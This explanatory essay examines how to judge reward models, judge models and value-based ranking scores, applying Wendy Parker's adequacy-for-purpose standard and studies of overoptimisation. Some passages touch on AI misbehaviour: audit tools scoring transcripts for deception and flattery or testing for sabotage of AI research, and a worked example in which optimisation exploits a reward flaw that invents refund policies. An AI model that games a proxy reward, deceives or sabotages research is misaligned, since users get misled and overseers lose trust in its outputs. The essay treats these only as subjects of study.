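# Adequacy for purpose as the standard for judging computational models of human values

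## What is a value model, and what is it used for?

A value model is a computer program that scores things such as chatbot answers, social media posts or possible actions by how well they match what people value or prefer. The model's target is what the scores should represent, such as one user's taste, the majority view of a panel of raters, or a company's written code of conduct. Developers use value models to judge qualities that no mechanical check can verify, such as whether a letter of condolence is kind. Every value model gets some cases wrong, so anyone who relies on one needs a way to tell whether it is good. The usual standard is accuracy over a broad test set. Philosophers of science developed a rival standard for scientific models, called adequacy for purpose, which roughly means that a model is good enough for a stated use.

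The word "value" causes some confusion. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that in the mathematics of machine learning a "value" is a number that an algorithm keeps updating, while human values usually means moral or ethical principles. They prefer to call the kind of value model they study a "reward model", because developers use it as an optimisation target and it need not represent human values accurately.

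### Reward models

A reward model learns its scores from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. Someone asked two language models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer. Such comparisons are popular because most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

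To build the reward model, developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and attach an output that gives a single number. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to the rater's choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

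P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over many thousands of comparisons.

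The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102, so the comparisons don't determine a zero point, and a score of 3 does not by itself mean "acceptable". Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the data also don't show how an answer to one prompt compares with an answer to another. Liu, Shi and Sun therefore advise either fixing a convention for the scale or interpreting a reward model only by how it ranks answers.

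A single score also reflects many factors. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among them, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

### Judge models

A judge model is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that sets out criteria and asks for a grade. It doesn't have to be trained on its own set of comparisons, so a team can set one up in an afternoon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, describes three common formats. It gives sample prompts for rating one answer from 1 to 10 and for choosing the better of two answers, and it recommends grading against a reference answer for factual questions. Much of the demand for judge models comes from the volume of output to be graded. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a deployed system can produce in seconds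 as many outputs as expert annotators can cover with substantial effort.

Many judge models now work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arithmetic in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and a program divides the total weight of the true criteria by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a rubric for a medical question might have three criteria: the answer names the warning signs (weight 5), advises seeing a doctor (weight 3), and recommends a dangerous dose (weight −4). An answer that meets only the first and third criteria scores (5 − 4) / (5 + 3), or 0.125. Other teams show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating.

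What counts as good under a rubric depends partly on the judge, the language model that applies it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small language model with the same rubrics under five different judges. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the five trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, up from 0.257 before training. Training with the worst judge produced less than half the gain of training with the best. It therefore makes sense to count the rubric and its judge together as the value model, and to expect a different value model if the judge changes.

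### Content-ranking scores

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by predicted clicks, shares and likes. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a ranking score from values instead. They used Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which distinguishes 19 basic human values, among them caring, tradition, achievement and personal security. A language model rates each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user sets a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, with negative weights for values they want to see less of. The post's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value.

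If a user gives tradition a weight of 1, personal security 0.25 and reputation −0.5, a post rated 2, 4 and 2 on those values scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The user can see the weights, which is rarely possible with a reward model, and can change them with a slider. The ratings are still a language model's estimates. *Alexandria* (2025), a related system, draws its values from six value systems and labels each value as absent, weakly present or strongly present in a post.

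### Pairwise accuracy

The standard test of a reward model measures its pairwise accuracy on comparisons held back from training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of output pairs that a value model puts in the same order as the reference labels. If raters compared 1,000 pairs and the model scores the raters' choice higher in 720 of them, its pairwise accuracy is 72%. Random guessing would get 50%. Some benchmarks use larger sets. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the model must usually pick one correct answer out of four, so chance is 25%.

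The reference labels can come from people, automatic checks or other language models. For questions about factual accuracy, *RewardBench 2* uses labels that two language models agree on. Where the labels record people's choices, even a perfect model may not reach 100% accuracy. If people chose one answer over the other 73% of the time in every pair, a model that always picked the more popular answer would still disagree with 27% of individual choices. Pairwise accuracy also ignores how much better one answer is than the other, so a model loses as much for reversing a near tie as for preferring a dangerous answer to a sound one.

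### Ordering, auditing and steering

In their experiments, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected about 270 posts from each participant's Twitter/X feed, sorted them by score and showed the top twenty. The score determines which posts a person sees and in what order, but changing a post's score doesn't change the post. The reader responds to the ranking by scrolling on, stopping to read or moving a slider. Authors may eventually learn which kinds of posts rank highly and write more of them, but they see only the score's effects.

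An audit uses the score to reach a finding about a system. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked 16 language models from six developers against behaviour guidelines that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. They generated 20 test prompts for each statement in the guidelines, collected the models' responses, and had judge models mark whether each response adhered to the statement. A model's adherence rate is the average of these marks. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, evaluates whole conversations. An automated agent converses with the system under test in invented situations, and a judge model then scores the transcripts for traits such as deception and flattery. Researchers use the scores to choose the most worrying transcripts to read.

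The score in an audit thus determines what counts as a breach, which transcripts a human reads, and how one system compares with another. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. People and institutions respond to the score, but the audited system does not change during the audit. If its developer later trains it to get a better audit score, the same value model is being used for a different purpose.

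That job is steering an optimiser, where the score affects what a system, called the policy, produces. For a language model, the policy is the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. The simplest way to steer it is best-of-n: drawing n answers from the policy, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change, but the user sees only the selected answers, so the model and the selection step together behave like a new policy that favours high-scoring answers.

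Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which is called the policy. In one widely used version, the policy produces several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the value model scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. After thousands of rounds, the policy may give answers that it would almost never have given at the start. No person needs to look at the scores during this process, and the training algorithm responds to every regularity in them, including the mistakes.

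### Measuring how far an optimiser has moved

The proxy score is the score given by the value model in use, as distinct from the value it stands for. How hard an optimiser selects for this score matters a great deal. The common measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) of the optimised policy from the starting policy. To calculate it, we divide each answer's probability under the optimised policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm, and average the results over answers from the optimised policy. The KL divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as the optimised policy concentrates on answers that were rare under the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

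For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula by placing all possible answers on a scale u from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), so that a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the best of n answers, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

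| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence in nats | Chance that the kept answer outscores one fresh answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The last column is n/(n + 1) and describes only the proxy score. Best-of-4 and best-of-16 are light optimisation. Selection is strong by n = 1,000, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to test a prediction about its effects. The KL divergence grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of n, so going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats.

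Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value as many papers had assumed. Suppose a policy answers only "yes" or "no", with equal probability, and "yes" scores higher. However large n is, selection can at most make the answer always "yes", which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.8 for n = 16. The formula is close to the exact value when each possible answer is so unlikely that the n draws will hardly ever include duplicates, as is normal for answers of a few paragraphs.

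In reinforcement learning the KL divergence has no such formula, so developers estimate it from samples. They often also train the policy to maximise the average proxy score minus a constant times the KL divergence, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warn against using it to compare the two methods. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the score, which raises the divergence without any optimisation.

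A reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 72% might sort a feed, flag transcripts for a reviewer or drive a long training run. In the feed, it only scores posts that people have already written. In the training run, the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores well, possibly as far as overoptimisation, where a higher proxy score means a lower true value. The model's accuracy is 72% in every case, so that number alone may not be enough to judge whether the model is good.

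## What does it mean for a value model to be adequate for a purpose?

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) gave exact definitions of the everyday idea of a good-enough model. Her examples include climate models, drug studies and geography teaching, and she meant the definitions to apply to any kind of tool. They may therefore help in judging a reward model whose pairwise accuracy is 72% whether it is used in a feed, an audit or a training run.

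### The view that Parker opposes

Parker contrasts adequacy for purpose with the view that a model's quality depends only on how accurately and completely it represents its target. Anyone who chooses a reward model by its accuracy over a broad test set comes close to holding this view.

Scientists usually know from the outset that a model is false as a description, because it simplifies some processes and leaves others out. If its results fit the observations, people may still say the observations have confirmed the model, and then trust its other results, including ones that the simplifications distort. Parker thinks evaluators should test a narrower claim, for instance that the model is adequate for predicting one quantity.

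Modellers also misrepresent things deliberately. Someone who wants to know how much a process contributes to a system's behaviour can leave that process out of the model and see what changes. The reduced model is less accurate than the full one but better for this purpose.

Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, make a similar argument about scientific theories. They note that a Swiss Army knife does more jobs than a bread knife but costs more and cuts bread less well. They also say that a person who wants to predict many kinds of fact, and never wants to think about which theory to use for which, would be right to insist on general accuracy. They compare this person to a shopper who drives hundreds of miles to a store that sells everything because choosing among the local shops takes thought. A company that wants a single reward model for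 all its products has a similar reason to care about overall accuracy. Parker can agree, since she counts accurate representation as one purpose a model may have.

*Model Evaluation* (Parker 2024), a handbook chapter with the same title as the earlier paper, also lists relevant similarity among the ways to think about quality. A model has relevant similarity when it resembles its target in the respects that matter. An evaluator's choice of conception determines, among other things, whether they have to look at anything besides the model and its target.

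### Earlier versions of the idea

Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, complained that much of the writing on model evaluation relied on absolute measures, which ignored the context of use. Weil argued that a model's adequacy depends on its purpose and on the outlook of the people who must use the results.

A much better-known warning came in 1994, when Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz published a paper in *Science* on computer models in the earth sciences. They objected to the words "verification" and "validation", arguing that nobody can establish with certainty that a model's assumptions are true, and that a model that has predicted well so far may fail next time. They accepted that a good fit with observations partly "confirms" a model. Parker, who found over 1,800 citations of the paper by 2019, thinks even this goes too far when everyone knows the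 model is false.

In 2010 Parker proposed that evaluators should try to find out whether a model is adequate for the purposes that interest them. Parker cites Anna Alexandrova's *Adequacy-for-Purpose*, from the same journal issue, for the point that these purposes are often narrow and local. An example would be finding the source of an unusual contaminant in one river. In a 2018 paper, Adrian Currie treated models as tools. An engineer's model of an unbuilt bridge has nothing yet to resemble, and it succeeds if it gives the outputs the design requires.

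By 2020 some scientists and philosophers supported the view, but Parker observed that they had said little about what "adequate" meant. Her own earlier papers had also said little about it. Winsberg and Harvard's introductory book *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (2024) has since devoted a section to the concept, with three cases from the atmospheric sciences.

### Success in one instance and reliability in a context

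On a very weak notion, a model would be adequate if there were some possible way to use it that sometimes achieved the purpose. Parker sets this notion aside and defines two stronger ones, which in slightly simplified wording are:

- **Adequacy in an instance.** Model M is adequate for purpose P in one instance of use if and only if the user achieves P by using M in that instance.
- **Adequacy in a context.** Model M is adequate for purpose P in a context of use C if and only if people who use M in instances of type C are very likely to achieve P.

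A context of use consists of a type of user, a way of using the model, and a range of circumstances.

Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether rising greenhouse gas concentrations from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950. She correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate for her purpose in that instance, even if she would often go wrong by using it in a similar way to explain other changes in the climate.

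Parker's example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its developers want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center to be able to predict whether the surge will exceed preset hazardous levels at certain places on the US coast during a 48-hour period. The forecasters follow a particular method for producing predictions, and they work in the usual circumstances, including working computers and a climate like today's. Because they need more than a single success, the model is adequate in this context if forecasters who use it in this way are very likely to predict correctly whether the surge will exceed those levels.

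The purpose also determines how much accuracy the forecasters need. Suppose the hazardous level at a harbour is 2 metres. If the true surge is 4 metres, a prediction of 3 metres is off by a metre but still leads to the right warning. If the true surge is 2.1 metres, an error of 20 centimetres can lead to the wrong one.

Parker doesn't put a number on "very likely" but lets it vary with the importance of the purpose, so an evaluator has to choose a figure. She also points out that a model can be adequate in a context that never arises, because the definition concerns what would happen if people used it there. We can therefore ask whether a model is adequate as people use it now, or whether it would be adequate if highly competent users followed an ideal method. A developer might sincerely claim that a product would be adequate under ideal use when its buyers need it to be adequate as they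 use it now.

A value model that succeeds once may have been lucky, but luck is unlikely to make it reliable across a whole context unless the evaluator defines that context to include only a few cases.

### Fitness as a matter of degree

A model either is or isn't adequate for a given purpose in a given context. But people can achieve many purposes to a greater or lesser extent, and for these Parker uses the term "fitness". Her example is a model for teaching world geography to high school students in Illinois. She ranks the possible levels of achievement from the minimum acceptable, Pmin, to the most that anyone wants, Pmax. The higher the level a model is adequate for, the fitter it is.

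A model is adequate in a context only if success is very likely, so fitness differs from average performance. Suppose Pmin is a gain of 2 points on a geography test. With one teaching model, classes almost always gain at least 5 points. With a second, classes gain 15 points two times out of three and otherwise gain nothing, for an average of 10. The first model is fitter despite its lower average. The second isn't adequate even for Pmin, because a two-in-three chance of success isn't "very likely". Benchmarks for value models mostly report averages, so a higher score doesn't by itself mean greater fitness in Parker's sense.

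### Five things that a model must suit together

Parker argues that an adequate model must jointly suit the target (T), the user (U), the method (W), the background circumstances (B) and the purpose (P), so a good relation between the model and its target is not enough. She describes these five things as the dimensions of a problem space, and an adequate model as a solution within it.

A model can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Vibrations in the room may disrupt a delicate physical model that a teacher uses in class. A set of equations may be very accurate but too complex to give people the explanation they want. A predictive computer model may contain a simplification that amplifies the errors forecasters commonly make when they estimate the starting conditions from data.

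In the forecasting case, the problem is the combination of the model and the method used to estimate the starting conditions. With a better method, forecasters might use the same model successfully. Parker concludes that the method can affect how a model ought to represent its target, because a simplification that is harmless with one method can ruin the predictions with another.

More than one model is usually adequate for a given purpose. A model may predict well because all its errors are small, or because its large errors mostly cancel out. To find out whether a new drug relieves symptoms better than an existing one, one scientist may test it on animals and another may simulate how it binds to molecules in the body. The animals and the simulation may both be adequate models, though they have almost nothing in common.

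### The Rhine delta and the climate models

The Dutch government had to decide how to protect the Rhine delta from floods and keep it supplied with fresh water for the rest of the century, without knowing how much the climate would change. In *Fit for purpose?*, Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues (2014) built a fast, simplified model of the water system for this decision. Its purpose was to screen and rank policy pathways, which are sequences of actions such as raising a dike now and diverting a river later.

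Speed mattered because planners had so many combinations to try. *Preparing the Dutch delta for future droughts* (ter Maat, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2014) reports that a detailed model of the country's water system took three days to simulate one year, and more than 100 days to simulate 35 years. Comparing 20 pathways under 10 climate scenarios would require 200 of these 35-year simulations. Run one at a time, they would take more than 50 years, while the programme for preparing the decision lasted five.

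The fast model still had to be accurate enough. Haasnoot and colleagues expressed the accuracy they needed as closed questions, which have definite answers. For example, they checked whether the model put past water levels in a set of important lakes on the right side of the thresholds where serious damage begins. Parker notes that they also praised the model as transparent and easy to adapt, which mattered because they wanted to explore options with the people affected.

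The simple model was not better for every purpose. Haasnoot and colleagues expected planners to use a complex model after it for detail. In the national programme's work on drought, ter Maat and colleagues found the detailed model better for assessing regional measures, partly because people from each region recognised their own area in it. Planners used a fast model to find promising actions and the detailed one to evaluate those they preferred. If they had chosen by accuracy alone, they would have used the detailed model throughout, even when it couldn't give them answers in time.

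A more recent case concerns climate sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the temperature near the earth's surface responds to rising greenhouse gas concentrations. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how many new climate models gave values outside a range that had been stable for decades. These models represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and did well on a range of performance measures, and their developers thought them at least as good as the previous generation. Under the common practice of "model democracy", scientists would have given them the same weight as other leading models, which would have produced estimates of future warming substantially more alarming than those from decades of earlier research.

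After further tests, climate scientists gave some of the models less weight, or left them out, when they estimated future warming, because they doubted that those models had climate sensitivity right. They kept the same models at full weight when they estimated some other variables. This difference is hard to explain if the scientists were judging each model by its overall accuracy, because a single overall grade would have led to the same treatment for every variable.

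### One reward model in three contexts of use

Parker doesn't discuss reward models, so applying her account to them is an inference from it.

Suppose a company has trained a reward model on customers' choices between two answers to the same question. Its pairwise accuracy is 72%. The company also runs a chatbot and a help forum where customers answer each other's questions. The table gives Parker's five items for three possible uses of the model.

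| | Ranking | Auditing | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (T) | Customers' preferences among answers posted on the forum | Customers' preferences among the current chatbot's answers | Customers' preferences among any answers the chatbot might learn to give |
| User (U) | Customers reading the forum | The company's reviewers | The engineers who train the chatbot |
| Method (W) | Sort the answers to each question by score | Read the 200 lowest-scoring answers out of 10,000 | Keep the best of n answers, or train the chatbot to score highly |
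| Circumstances (B) | Customers write the answers without seeing the scores | The chatbot doesn't change during the audit | The answers depend on the scores, and nobody reads most of them |
| Purpose (P) | Readers find a good answer among the first three | Reviewers find most of the serious failures | Customers get better answers than before |

Success in one column doesn't show that the model will succeed in another. In the audit, for example, the method is likely to cause trouble. Scores for answers to different questions may not be comparable, so the 200 lowest may belong to questions where every answer scores low. Reviewers might then miss serious failures, even if the model correctly ranked every pair of answers to the same question. The company could keep the model and change the method. It could have an older chatbot answer the same 10,000 questions and ask reviewers to read the cases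 where the new answer scores furthest below the old one.

For steering, the method includes how strongly the company selects for a high proxy score. Best-of-n makes this easy to see, because n is a number that the engineers choose. Suppose the reward model has one serious flaw: it gives its highest scores to answers that invent a generous refund policy. The chatbot produces such an answer once in every 1,000 draws, and all its other answers are acceptable. The company ends up with a bad answer whenever at least one of the n draws has the flaw, which happens with probability

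1 − 0.999ⁿ

The share of bad answers is 0.4% for n = 4 and 63% for n = 1,000. Suppose the purpose is to give the customer an acceptable answer, and the company takes "very likely" to mean at least 95% of the time. The same reward model, with the same pairwise accuracy, is then adequate for n = 4 and inadequate for n = 1,000. It becomes inadequate at n = 52, where the share of bad answers first exceeds 5%.

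The question "Is this reward model adequate for improving the chatbot?" is therefore incomplete. The engineers have to specify how many answers they will draw, or how far they will let reinforcement learning move the policy. If they increase the optimisation pressure, they are asking about a new context of use, and their earlier success is only indirect evidence about it. The strength of the optimiser fits better under "method" than under "circumstances" because the engineers choose it, but the verdict would be the same either way, since both belong to the context of use.

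Malik and colleagues found evidence that the optimiser matters in this way. A reward model's accuracy on their benchmark was a good predictor of its performance in best-of-n. For PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, results also depended on details of the training set-up that a general accuracy score doesn't capture. They concluded that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning from human feedback. This evidence supports counting the optimiser as part of the method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation pressure, because best-of-n and PPO differ in more than strength.

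Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, define a similar notion for reward models, which they call suitability. They start with the model's confidence, the Bradley-Terry probability that it gives to the answer people preferred. They then alter the test data to imitate a real-world scenario, for instance by adding typos to the questions or changing the format of the answers. The model is suitable for that scenario if

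average confidence on the original data − average confidence on the altered data ≤ m

where m is the largest drop that the user will tolerate. If the average falls from 0.80 to 0.73, the model is suitable for a user who sets m at 0.10 and unsuitable for one who sets it at 0.05. Zang and colleagues offer no universal value for m, much as Parker leaves "very likely" open.

Their definition covers part of what Parker means by circumstances, but it leaves out the user's goal and the optimiser. It also measures only the drop in confidence, so a reward model that was equally poor on the original and altered data would count as suitable, even though it might not be adequate for anything people want to do with it.

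### Katzav's objection that the standard is too demanding

An evaluator who has to consider five things jointly may work hard and still not reach an answer. Climate scientists, for example, often can't tell whether their models are adequate for predicting long-term changes to within a given margin of error. The philosopher Joel Katzav argued in 2014 that they should therefore ask instead whether the models' results of interest are "real possibilities", which roughly means that we have no good reason to rule them out.

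Parker replies that Katzav has only changed the purpose. Scientists can ask whether a climate model is adequate for revealing real possibilities, and they are better placed to answer that question than the one about margins of error. More generally, she recommends that when it is unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, evaluators look for a related purpose that is easier to achieve and still interests them. They may remain unsure about every purpose they care about, but Parker regards this as an unfortunate limit on their knowledge rather than a fault in the standard.

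The reply answers Katzav, but it also makes the view less informative. If Parker can redescribe a rival standard as one more purpose, then accepting her view commits an evaluator to little beyond stating the purpose and the context of use. Even that would be a change for value models, since benchmark scores are usually reported without either. Her advice about easier purposes also has limits. A company that can't tell whether its reward model is adequate for training a chatbot may find that the model is adequate for choosing answers for reviewers to read. This is useful, but the company still has no good reason to go ahead with the training.

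### The objection about misplaced blame

Someone might use a model that represents its target almost perfectly and still fail because their method introduces errors. By Parker's definitions, the model was inadequate for the purpose in that instance, which seems unfair because the method was at fault.

Parker has several answers. The verdict applies only to that instance or context, and the same model would no doubt be adequate in many others. Scientists also often want this kind of verdict, because their method may be imperfect but still the best they can manage, and they need to know whether they will succeed with it. Finally, finding a model inadequate in a context does not mean that someone should fix the model, since improving the method may be the better remedy.

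The refund example shows why this last answer matters for value models. The company could retrain the reward model to remove the flaw, or it could draw 4 answers instead of 1,000. Drawing fewer answers would take less compute but lose some of the improvement from selection. Parker's definitions don't determine which remedy the company should choose, but they allow for both. If the engineers blamed only the reward model, they might never consider drawing fewer answers.

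These answers work best when the same people know both the model and its context of use. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separated from the people who use it. The paper criticizes a related account by Alisa Bokulich and Parker of how to judge data models, and its main example comes from microbiome research.

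The same difficulty seems likely to arise for reward models that developers publish for anyone to download, since the developers can't test contexts they don't know about. Advice from Malik and colleagues would reduce this difficulty. They warn teams doing reinforcement learning against simply downloading the top model on their benchmark, and suggest that each team instead follow that model's training recipe in its own set-up. The team that runs the optimiser would then also have built the value model, and could judge the two together.

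## Why is overall accuracy not enough to judge a value model?

The invented refund policy from the earlier example hardly affects accuracy. Only about one in 500 random pairs of the chatbot's answers includes it, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But when the reward model picks the best of 1,000 answers, the invented policy appears in 63% of the answers that customers see. A reward model with 71% accuracy and no such flaw would be better for that job, although a benchmark would rank it below the 72% model.

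The general argument against relying on overall accuracy runs as follows:

1. Testers measure pairwise accuracy on a particular collection of pairs, and another collection may give another figure.
2. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores.
3. It counts every wrongly ordered pair alike.
4. The uses of a value model differ in which pairs come up, whether gaps matter, and which errors do damage.
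5. Therefore one accuracy figure can't settle whether a model is adequate for all of these uses.

Statements 1 to 3 follow from the definition of pairwise accuracy, but Statement 4 is an empirical claim that could be false. If a model's errors were spread evenly across all kinds of answers, its overall accuracy might be a good guide to every use.

### If errors were only random noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out what would happen in such a case. They supposed that the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Let R be the share of the variation in the proxy score that comes from the true value. Their formula for accuracy is an integral, which simplifies to

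pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π

When someone selects answers for a high proxy score, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of R points of true value. An accuracy of 72% gives R = 0.41, and an accuracy of 90% gives R = 0.90. Under these assumptions, the accuracy is enough to work out how much of the improvement is real.

To test how well accuracy predicts the results of optimisation, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the reference and the other nine as proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain from optimising the proxy with the gain from optimising the reference directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that accuracy put the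 results in exactly the right order.

Accuracy was informative, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. With one reference model, heavy best-of-n selection caused almost no loss of true value. With another, it caused a clear loss for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those for the first. Independent noise can't explain that difference, so the kind of errors a model makes also matters.

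### Which pairs the test contains

One reward model can be more accurate than another on one set of answers and less accurate on a different set. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models that differed only in their training pairs. The pairs ranged from only answers by the policy itself, the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia, to only answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other language models. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the reference score, which the experiment treated as true.

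The table shows three of the five, along with a specially altered model and the reference score. The variance column matters below.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
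| Altered: perfect order, small gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Reference score | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

On a benchmark built from other models' answers, the model trained only on UltraFeedback would score 13 points higher than the one trained on the policy's answers, but it scores 7 points lower on the answers that come up in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this, which are accurate on other models' answers but inaccurate on the policy's own, trained the policy poorly and tended to raise the proxy score without raising the reference score.

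The obvious remedy, testing a reward model on answers from the policy it will steer, gave mixed results when Wen and colleagues tried it. The rank correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers in each pair mattered more than which language model had written them. The most informative tests paired middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n, and very good answers with middling ones for PPO. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO optimizes the policy more strongly, so the reward model has to distinguish among good answers for more of the training run.

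The topic of the questions also matters. In the best-of-n experiments, accuracy on mathematical questions had a correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on easy chat questions. Matching the topic didn't help for PPO, where accuracy in mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with mathematical results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of question influence one another during PPO training.

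### How far apart the scores are

Better-chosen pairs would not solve everything, because accuracy on any set of pairs ignores the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues studied the gaps through reward variance. For a given prompt, it is

reward variance = average of (r(y) − r̄)²

where y is an answer drawn from the policy, r(y) is its score, and r̄ is the average score of the policy's answers. The variance is high when the reward model clearly separates the answers that the policy tends to give. It depends on the policy as well as on the reward model.

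Their first theorem concerns policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time it takes to raise the average true value by a given amount is at least

c × V^(−1/3)

where c depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and the structure of the policy's network. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The reason is that training nudges the policy towards answers that score above average, and when all the likely answers score about the same, the nudges are tiny. One might hope that they would soon grow. Razin and colleagues proved that they can't grow quickly, because low variance also shrinks the higher derivatives that would make them grow.

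A small example shows why accuracy doesn't help here. Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C with equal probability, and A is truly the best and C the worst. Two reward models use a scale from −1 to 1:

| | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 |
| Model 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.9 | 2 of 3 |

Model 1 uses the rest of its scale for answers that this policy hardly ever gives. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number for each answer, the push that training gives to an answer is

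probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

The average score is 0.50 under Model 1 and −0.30 under Model 2. The push towards A is therefore 1/3 × 0.01 under Model 1 and 1/3 × 1.30 under Model 2, so it is 130 times as strong under Model 2. Model 2 wrongly prefers C to B, but this does little harm because both score below average, so training pushes both down.

For this simple kind of policy, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while an almost completely inaccurate one produces it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one very good answer a high score and ranks all the others in the wrong order. With N possible answers, N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs contain that answer, so the model's accuracy can be as low as 2/N, or 0.2% for 1,000 answers. The inaccurate model works quickly only if the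 starting policy already gives the very good answer reasonably often.

The theorem covers only extreme cases, so Razin and colleagues ran experiments to test whether the effect matters in practice. They made the altered model in the first table by shrinking the gaps between the answers' reference scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale, since multiplying every score by 10 would otherwise multiply the variance by 100. They then trained the policy with each reward model for six passes through the prompts and repeated every run three times.

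The perfectly accurate altered model raised the reference score significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in reference score. Accuracy's correlation with the gain was −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These results come from only six reward models, including the one the researchers altered to make their point. The researchers also note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain.

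Razin and colleagues also tested four publicly available reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, using several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that produced the largest gain varied by policy. They use another theorem to explain how this can happen. Suppose answers A and B are both excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that almost never produces A learns very little from the first model but may learn quickly from the second.

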